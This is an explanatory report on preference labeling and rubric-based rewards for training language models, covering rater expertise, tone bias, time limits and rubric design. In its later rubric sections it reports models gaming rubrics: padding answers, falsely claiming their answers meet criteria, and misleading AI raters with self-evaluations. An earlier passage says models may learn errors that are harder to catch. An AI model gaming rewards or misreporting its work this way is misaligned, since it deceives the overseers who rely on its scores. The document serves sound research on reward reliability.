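NVIDIA looked for raters who were more likely to know the facts already. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared answers to about 40,000 requests. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and technology, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. These specialist categories made up 54% of the data. NVIDIA encouraged raters to check claims with a search engine but did not require it, and it banned AI tools. Skywork required raters to search and allowed them to use AI tools.

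Raters also had to skip some tasks. Those without programming expertise skipped anything that required writing or understanding real code, which keeps guesses out of the data. Everyone skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. NVIDIA could hardly supply a doctor for each medical question, so this rule is understandable. But it means the labels can teach a reward model very little about the requests where a reassuring wrong answer does the most harm, such as a parent asking for the right dose of a painkiller.

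The guidelines kept all five attribute scales from the earlier HelpSteer datasets, now numbered from 1 to 5, and added boxes for problems such as incorrect information. When choosing between two answers, however, raters were to put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Helpfulness is supposed to take account of correctness, but it also covers any other quality the rater considers relevant, which could include tone. The conventional reward models learned only from the overall preference, so any specialist knowledge reached them through a judgment that tone could still affect.

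NVIDIA gave useful advice on weighing errors. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. Another gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, although it contains more mistakes, because the user asked about the winner. Raters therefore need to know which facts matter as well as which are false.

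At least three people compared each pair of answers. As in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA kept the three judgments that were closest together, which can discard the judgment of the only person who found an error. It dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or if anyone had rejected both answers. After this filtering, agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was practically the same for science specialists and general raters. This figure doesn't measure how often specialists disagreed before the filtering.

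Presentation still affected the reward model's choices after training on specialist labels. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on all the English data, about 42% of which came from science and code specialists, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how often it chose the correct answer when that answer was short and plain, alongside the rate for a model trained on the other languages.

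| Incorrect answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Also short and plain | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Longer, with headings, lists and bold type | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The English model did little better than guessing when the false answer was long and well formatted. The effect was particularly strong for labels from software engineers. A reward model trained only on those labels was right just 54.8% of the time on a separate test of whether code works. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because NVIDIA had asked these raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Engineers reasonably want readable code, but here the preferences about presentation that came with their expertise affected the labels.

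Wu and Aji's well-educated raters recognized factual errors much better than crowdworkers did, but they also gave longer answers too much credit for accuracy. Experts are also scarce, so some developers ask them to write the criteria for an answer in advance and have other people do the grading.

### Reviewing a model's verdict

A cheaper aid is a critique from a second model that lists which claims in the answer may be wrong and why. The rater then checks those claims instead of starting from scratch. Skywork used a simpler version to save time. For questions with objective answers, a language model marked each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it and made the final decision.

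Whether this raises d depends on what people do with the model's opinion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Participants saw tables from company reports and had to accept or reject a greenhouse gas emissions figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. The task resembles that of a rater who receives a model's verdict on a claim, although it was not preference labeling.

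Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Perhaps it was too small or seemed out of reach, but the researchers also suspect that people were already trying and that the difficulty of the task held them back. The types of error that people caught fit this explanation. They noticed wrong digits 82% of the time and figures from the wrong row or year about 77% of the time, but they noticed mistakes that required an understanding of accounting rules only 31% of the time.

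The researchers also required half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants overlooked more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A similar rule in preference labeling could lead raters to miss errors, because accepting a claim is easier if they must find a source only when they call it false. Developers could ask for a source in both cases, at least for the claims on which an answer depends.

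Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than either change. Among the 1,230 participants who had taken an earlier survey about AI, skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Whether the first three suggestions were correct or incorrect made no clear difference to later decisions, so planting a few errors at the start of a session may not be enough to make trusting raters careful.

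A written critique gives reasons, so a rater can evaluate it more easily than a bare verdict. But a fluent, confident critique of a correct answer could mislead the rater, just as a confident answer can. A rater may also take a claim as approved when the critique doesn't object to it, but a critic similar to the model that wrote the answer may share its mistakes and fail to flag them.

### What a few minutes can cover

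At ten minutes each, WebGPT's roughly 21,500 comparisons add up to about 3,600 hours of work. Google's contractors had as little as three minutes for some of Bard's answers. Skywork's annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, and the whole project took about nine months. Ten seconds is not enough to check anything, so even a protocol that requires searching must rely on raters, or on a model run beforehand, to identify which pairs need a search.

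A rough calculation shows how much a partial check helps. Suppose two answers make 12 claims in total, one of them false, and the rater has time to check three at random. The chance of checking the false claim is 0.25. If the rater has a 0.30 chance of noticing the error without checking, the overall chance of finding it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475. The less careful rater described at the start of this section would have to check six of the 12 claims to reach the required 0.65.

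Raters probably look up the claims that sound doubtful, which makes them more likely to miss errors stated with confidence. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, although they had instructions to check facts online. It would be safer to list the claims first and then check the ones the answer depends on most. Several raters could also divide the list.

Time limits cause another problem when a developer trains a model on the results. The model loses reward only for errors that the three-minute check catches, so it has some incentive to make mistakes that are harder to find, even if nobody intends it, much as WebGPT had an incentive to choose convincing references. A short check may therefore work less well on the trained model's answers than on today's. A developer could test this by giving a random sample of pairs a much longer check and tracking how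 many errors the short one misses.

### Measuring and removing the pull of tone

The experiments with search tools and the Skywork protocol measured accuracy, as did *Bias in the Loop*, but none measured whether tone influenced raters less after they checked facts. The closest results concern length and formatting. When the incorrect answer was longer, more heavily formatted or both, Skywork's new 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct answer 86.5% of the time, up from 49.3% for its predecessor. But the new model also had far more training data, most of which no person had checked, so verification may explain only part of the improvement.

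Accuracy and the effect of tone can differ greatly. For example, we can compare the choices of the less careful rater described earlier when the wrong answer is warm with that rater's choices when it is as plain as the correct one (h = 0 and w_t = 0).

| | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer warm | Loss due to warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check (d = 0.3) | 0.646 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| Check (d = 0.9) | 0.858 | 0.622 | 0.236 |
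| Check that also removes the halo | 0.858 | 0.786 | 0.072 |

In the first two rows, checking nearly doubles the probability of a correct choice when the wrong answer is warm, but most of the loss due to warmth remains. In the third row, a rater who has confirmed the error no longer gives the warm answer any extra credit for correctness. An experiment could settle the open question of which row is more realistic. Some raters would check the facts and others would not, and both groups would rate the same claims in a warm and a plain version.

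Such versions could also be used in labeling itself. A language model would rewrite each answer in neutral prose, keeping every claim. One rater would check the rewritten answer and score its correctness, and another would score the original's tone. This goes further than DeepMind's approach of asking for correctness first, because a rater who has read the original already has an impression of it. With a separate correctness score and no halo, the less careful rater in the toy model would prefer the correct answer with a probability of 0.646 even without a check, compared with 0.450 for a separate scale alone. The rewriting doesn't reveal the error, though, so the rater would still need to check the claims.

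The main danger is that neutral wording can change what an answer claims. "This is certainly a virus, so you can skip the doctor" is bad advice if the cause is uncertain. A rewriting model that treats "certainly" as tone might produce "This may be a virus", which is true, and the rater would then give a good score to an answer the user never saw. An AI rater asked to compare the two versions may not catch the change, since the raters in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. The instructions would have to tell the rewriting model to keep every expression of certainty, and a person would have to compare at least a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

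## Rubrics that put correctness first

A rubric is a list of what a correct answer to a particular question must contain. Once a specialist has written it, other people or AI raters can use it to check every answer to that question, so the specialist's work improves many labels rather than the single label improved by checking one answer. Instead of choosing the better answer, the rater answers a series of narrow yes-or-no questions. The HelpSteer scales define correctness once for all requests, whereas a rubric can include the particular fact that matters for one request.

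### Scoring an answer item by item

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a score as follows:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues give essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, which they call a pitfall, has a weight of 0.9.

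Suppose someone has spilled boiling water on their forearm and asks what to do. Answer A sympathizes and explains when to see a doctor, but wrongly says that two minutes under the tap is plenty. Answer B gives the right cooling time in a flat tone and doesn't mention doctors. The rubric below is invented, but its weights follow those of Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | A (warm, wrong) | B (plain, correct) |
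|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Fact: avoid ice and butter | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Fact: cover it with cling film or a clean non-stick dressing | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety: see a doctor if the burn is larger than the person's hand | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Tone: acknowledge the pain | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A wins although its main piece of advice is wrong. Only the items on which the answers differ affect the ranking. A loses 1.0 for the cooling time, while B loses 1.0 for the missing warning and 0.3 for its tone. Without the tone item, which has the smallest weight, the answers would tie. Equal weights would widen A's lead to 0.80 against 0.60. Doubling the three factual weights puts B ahead, 0.80 to 0.69. A rubric with more items on safety and tone would need a larger factor.

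A gate on the factual items works whatever the weights are. If an answer must meet all three to score anything, A gets 0 and B still gets 0.67. But an answer recommending 15 minutes of cooling gets the same 0 as one recommending butter. If all of a model's attempts at a hard question fail, the model also can't learn which came closest. A softer gate, like the correctness threshold in the Berlin Wall example, would give a failing answer only its points for facts. A would then score 0.41, and an answer with every listed fact right would always beat one with a listed fact wrong.

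*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related design that combines criteria in a hierarchy and handles critical violations separately. Its examples of critical violations are repetitive text and inconsistent language, but a developer could treat a dangerous factual error the same way.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The survey warns that good average results on HealthBench hide dangerous weaknesses, since performance drops by a third in the worst case. An average over criteria can hide a failure in the same way, as answer A's score does.

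Few developers can hire 262 physicians to write rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write them for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer to each question as a guide. The rubrics contain 7.5 items on average. The researchers intended the labels "essential" and "optional" to make factual correctness outweigh secondary qualities such as stylistic clarity.

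One of their published rubrics shows that putting correctness first is harder than it sounds. It grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid overcorrection is risky. With the weights above, an answer that calculated correctly and then recommended all 780 could score 0.38, while one that gave only the safe dose would score at most 0.36. The rubric can therefore rank an answer recommending about five times the reference dose above a terse, safe one, even though none of its items concerns tone.

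Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics in training by using them to reward a small Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the AI rater. The table shows the trained models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

| What the AI rater used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
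| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 percentage points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added 12. A model can apparently write a rubric about as useful as a physician's if it is given the right answer. Some of the improvement may be due to the test, which also uses rubrics and an AI rater. But rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science exam, where presentation can't earn points. The best version scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than a model trained on the AI rater's overall scores.

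Two other results are less encouraging for correctness-first weighting. In the most successful method, the AI rater received the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate marks. The rater then decides how much each item counts, so tone can influence the score again. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics also did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). Neither result is about tone specifically, but they show no sign that the labels made the model more accurate.

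A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information" and "is concise", worked worse than a separate rubric for each question. That makes sense because a rater who doesn't know how long to cool a burn isn't helped by being told to check that the information is correct.

### Preference labels from legal rubrics

Rubrics can also produce ordinary preference labels. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, used them to build a test for reward models from Chinese legal questions:

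1. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer.
2. About 30 AI models answered the questions.
3. An AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100 against the rubric, or a simple formula did so where possible. For predicted prison sentences, for instance, the formula took off one point for each month of error.
4. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores, requiring the better one to rank in the top half.
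5. A law student compared the two answers using the rubric, and the pair stayed in the dataset only if the student agreed with the automatic ranking.

One question asks what an agency should do if a company doesn't pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric requires the exact surcharge, which is 3% a day up to the amount of the original fine. The losing answer gives its advice in three numbered steps but describes the surcharge only as generally staying below "a specified proportion". The winning answer is a dense paragraph with the right figure. The rubric directs attention to the missing figure, whereas someone choosing the more helpful answer without it could easily prefer the numbered steps.

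The students were instructed to compare the final answers on the rubric first. If the answers were similar on the rubric, a serious professional error or another clear fault could decide the ranking. Students were to consider the reasoning before the final answer only when the final answers were close in quality. They could ask a language model to help them understand a long question but not to analyze the answers. Five students spent 560 hours on this, about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs in the final dataset.

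In a blind check of a small sample, students agreed with each other 79% of the time and with the automatic ranking 80% of the time. Agreement between students was highest on the writing tasks, at 96%. For these tasks, the instructions let annotators read the AI scorer's reasons before choosing, so some of that agreement may come from following the same hints. The final step also removes pairs on which the student and the AI scorer disagreed, but keeps pairs on which both made the same error.

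When Huang and colleagues tested AI raters on the finished pairs, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 86.9% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 91.8% with the reference answer but fell slightly, to 86.0%, when it had to write its own rubric first. For Kimi K2.5, writing a rubric reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suspect that the models wrote generic criteria about clarity and completeness and missed the legal point. Together with the HealthBench results, this suggests that a rubric helps raters judge correctness mainly when its author already knows the answer.

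### A fixed order of criteria

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI raters can apply criteria in a set order. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers based on a supplied text. If one answer declines to respond, the rater first decides whether the text contains the information needed to answer. If both answers respond, the rater should choose the more faithful one, whose claims the text better supports. Completeness decides between equally faithful answers, and conciseness between equally complete ones. Each pair tests one of these steps.

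The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a rater as correct only if it chose the right answer both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best rater, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. In question answering, it scored 84.4% on faithfulness but only 15.3% on conciseness, well below guessing. It evidently kept choosing the longer answer even though its instructions favored the shorter one. This error does little harm in this scheme because conciseness is the last criterion.

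o1's trouble with refusals is more serious. It correctly rejected the refusal in 96.0% of pairs when the text contained the information, but when the text didn't, it preferred the honest refusal to an invented answer in only 48.4%. Anthropic's reward model showed the same weakness in the presidential election example.

AI raters also sometimes reached the correct verdict using the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six raters' explanations and identify which criterion had decided each correct verdict. Counting only verdicts based on the intended criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The raters mostly used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but not for completeness and conciseness. Telling a rater which single criterion to apply helped only a little, so following the order of criteria was not the only difficulty.

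These raters date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are surely better. On the same benchmark, MiniCheck, a small model built only to detect unsupported claims, matched o1 on faithfulness in question answering (83.2%) and beat it on summaries (70.4% against 59.2%). A developer could therefore give the factual gate to a specialized checker and leave the other items to a general AI rater. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* adds another safeguard by showing the rater only the context it needs for each criterion, so a sympathetic opening can't influence a rater that doesn't need to see it.

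### Criteria for tone

Raters can also mark tone item by item. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this at OpenAI for answers to sensitive requests. The team had found that human annotators fall back on their own preferences when instructions are vague. For example, some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

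The researchers broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the answer contains a short apology, refuses clearly, or criticizes the user's request or values. The right combination depends on the request. A plain refusal should include a brief apology and no judgmental language. If someone asks for methods of self-harm, the answer should acknowledge their emotional state and still decline. Refusing an acceptable request is a fault.

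OpenAI didn't choose the weights by hand. For each request, a model wrote four answers, one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable, and the rules determined their proper ranking. The researchers then looked for weights that would reproduce it, by minimizing

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

averaged over pairs. R is the score from the ordinary reward model plus the weighted items. The loss for a pair reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

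This method would suit a correctness-first rubric. A developer could specify that the plain answer about the burn must score higher than the warm one, then fit the weights accordingly. The cooling-time item would have to outweigh the items that favor the warm answer plus any extra credit the ordinary reward model gives for warmth. The developer doesn't need to know how large that extra credit is, but the fitting data must include pairs in which the wrong answer is the warmer one.

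The table shows how OpenAI's researchers judged the trained models. They didn't know which model had written which answer.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a much better balance than the human labels. They also needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which the researchers used to refine the AI rater's prompts. Most of the statements are easy to judge by reading, and the largest AI rater marked them correctly 93.6% of the time. The smallest was correct only 43.8% of the time, so a very small model isn't suitable for this task. The experiment tested all the rules together and concerned safety, so it can't show whether tone items reduce factual errors.

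An item against flattery, such as "does not open by praising the user", would be just as easy to mark. It would remove one common way of charming a rater, although a model could learn to move the compliment to the second sentence. Such an item shouldn't apply everywhere. A rubric for the message to a friend who has lost his job might consist almost entirely of tone items. A factual gate would do no harm there, because the rubric would have no factual items to fail.

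### What nobody wrote down

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence against rubrics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the documents, either with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or by choosing the better of two. Each lawyer used only one method on any given task.

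| | Rubric | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Better document scored higher or chosen | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The lawyers recovered the intended ranking far better by simply choosing than by using a rubric, and in less than half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognize qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment that are hard to list in advance. They also note that a rubric doesn't prevent halo effects.

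However, "quality" in this study meant depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers did not plant factual errors in the weaker documents, so the results don't show which method catches errors better. The better documents also tended to be longer. To see how much this mattered, the researchers made new versions of the weaker documents that reversed which document in each pair was longer, then had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length.

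Direct choice beat guessing by 16.9 percentage points, and removing 66% of that leaves 5.7, close to the rubric's 4.2. This comparison may understate the advantage of direct choice, because thorough legal work often needs to be longer and the rubric scores may also have benefited from length. Still, much of what the rubrics missed could be surface quality that a correctness-first guideline is supposed to discount. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform a direct choice instead of replacing it. For factual questions, raters could mark the facts first and choose freely only between answers that pass.

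An omission from the rubric is more dangerous when the missing item is a false claim. Suppose answer B about the burn also recommended rubbing in toothpaste. No item mentions toothpaste, so the answer's score would stay at 0.67. A rubric can list common mistakes but not every possible one, so it also needs a general item such as "makes no other false claim". The rater has to check the rest of the answer to mark that item, which uses up some of the time the rubric was meant to save.

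### Training a model to satisfy the list

Models learn to exploit such gaps during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case, first reported by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which training improved a model's completeness by 1.07 points but lowered its factual correctness by 0.85 and its overall quality by 1.02. An AI rater with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while AI raters without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

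The rubrics caused this by rewarding what answers included much more than what they left out. About 90% of the weight was on items that an answer could meet by stating something, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. This encouraged the model to say as much as possible and did little to discourage mistakes. Even a stock line telling users to consult a doctor could earn safety points. Answer A about the burn benefits from the same weakness, because its sensible advice about doctors makes up for its wrong cooling time.

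A model can also earn credit just by sounding sure of itself. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question called for. At one stage of training, all eight of its attempts received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores on those prompts could not be used to rank the attempts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misled AI raters by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Confidence had a similar effect on Hosking's crowdworkers, but here training rewards the model for sounding confident.

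*OPD Before RL* addresses this problem by requiring the AI rater to quote the passage that meets each content item, then checking the quoted lines. A sentence such as "this fully explains the dosage" gets no credit if the answer doesn't contain the dosage. Quoting doesn't catch a false passage unless the item includes the correct value. An item that says "states how long to cool the burn" would give answer A full credit for its two minutes, while "states about 20 minutes" would not.

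*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, a method from other researchers that randomly leaves out rubric items at each training step so that the model never optimizes the same rubric twice. Exempting the factual items would be safer for a correctness-first rubric, because answer A would score a perfect 1 on the burn rubric if the cooling time were left out.

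### When the marks themselves are wrong

Rubrics let anyone see how a score came about. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) is an extreme example. A language model recorded ten attributes of each request and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight written rules converted the attributes into a verdict on each answer, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determined which answer won. The researchers could reproduce all 465 preference labels exactly from the records, without running the language model again.

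The attributes were much less certain than the calculation. On 200 requests that six people had also labeled, excluding ties and unusable outputs, the model matched only 76% of their most common judgments about whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 of its mistakes, it labeled a request as asking for steps when people had not.

One such mistake can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks a general question about a dangerous chemical for a class. Under the rules, an informative answer is helpful and a refusal is unjustified. If the model wrongly records that the student wants step-by-step instructions, the informative answer counts as harmful and the refusal as justified, so the refusal wins. The mistake is easy to find in the record, but only if someone checks it.

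Lyu and Rahmani also found that the answer affected how the model read the request. At first, the model recorded the attributes of the request and the answer together. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on which answer came with it. When the researchers had it read each request alone, 65 of the 465 labels reversed. Their paper is about refusals, but the finding suggests that for factual rubrics, it would be safer to decide what a correct answer must contain before anyone reads the answers.
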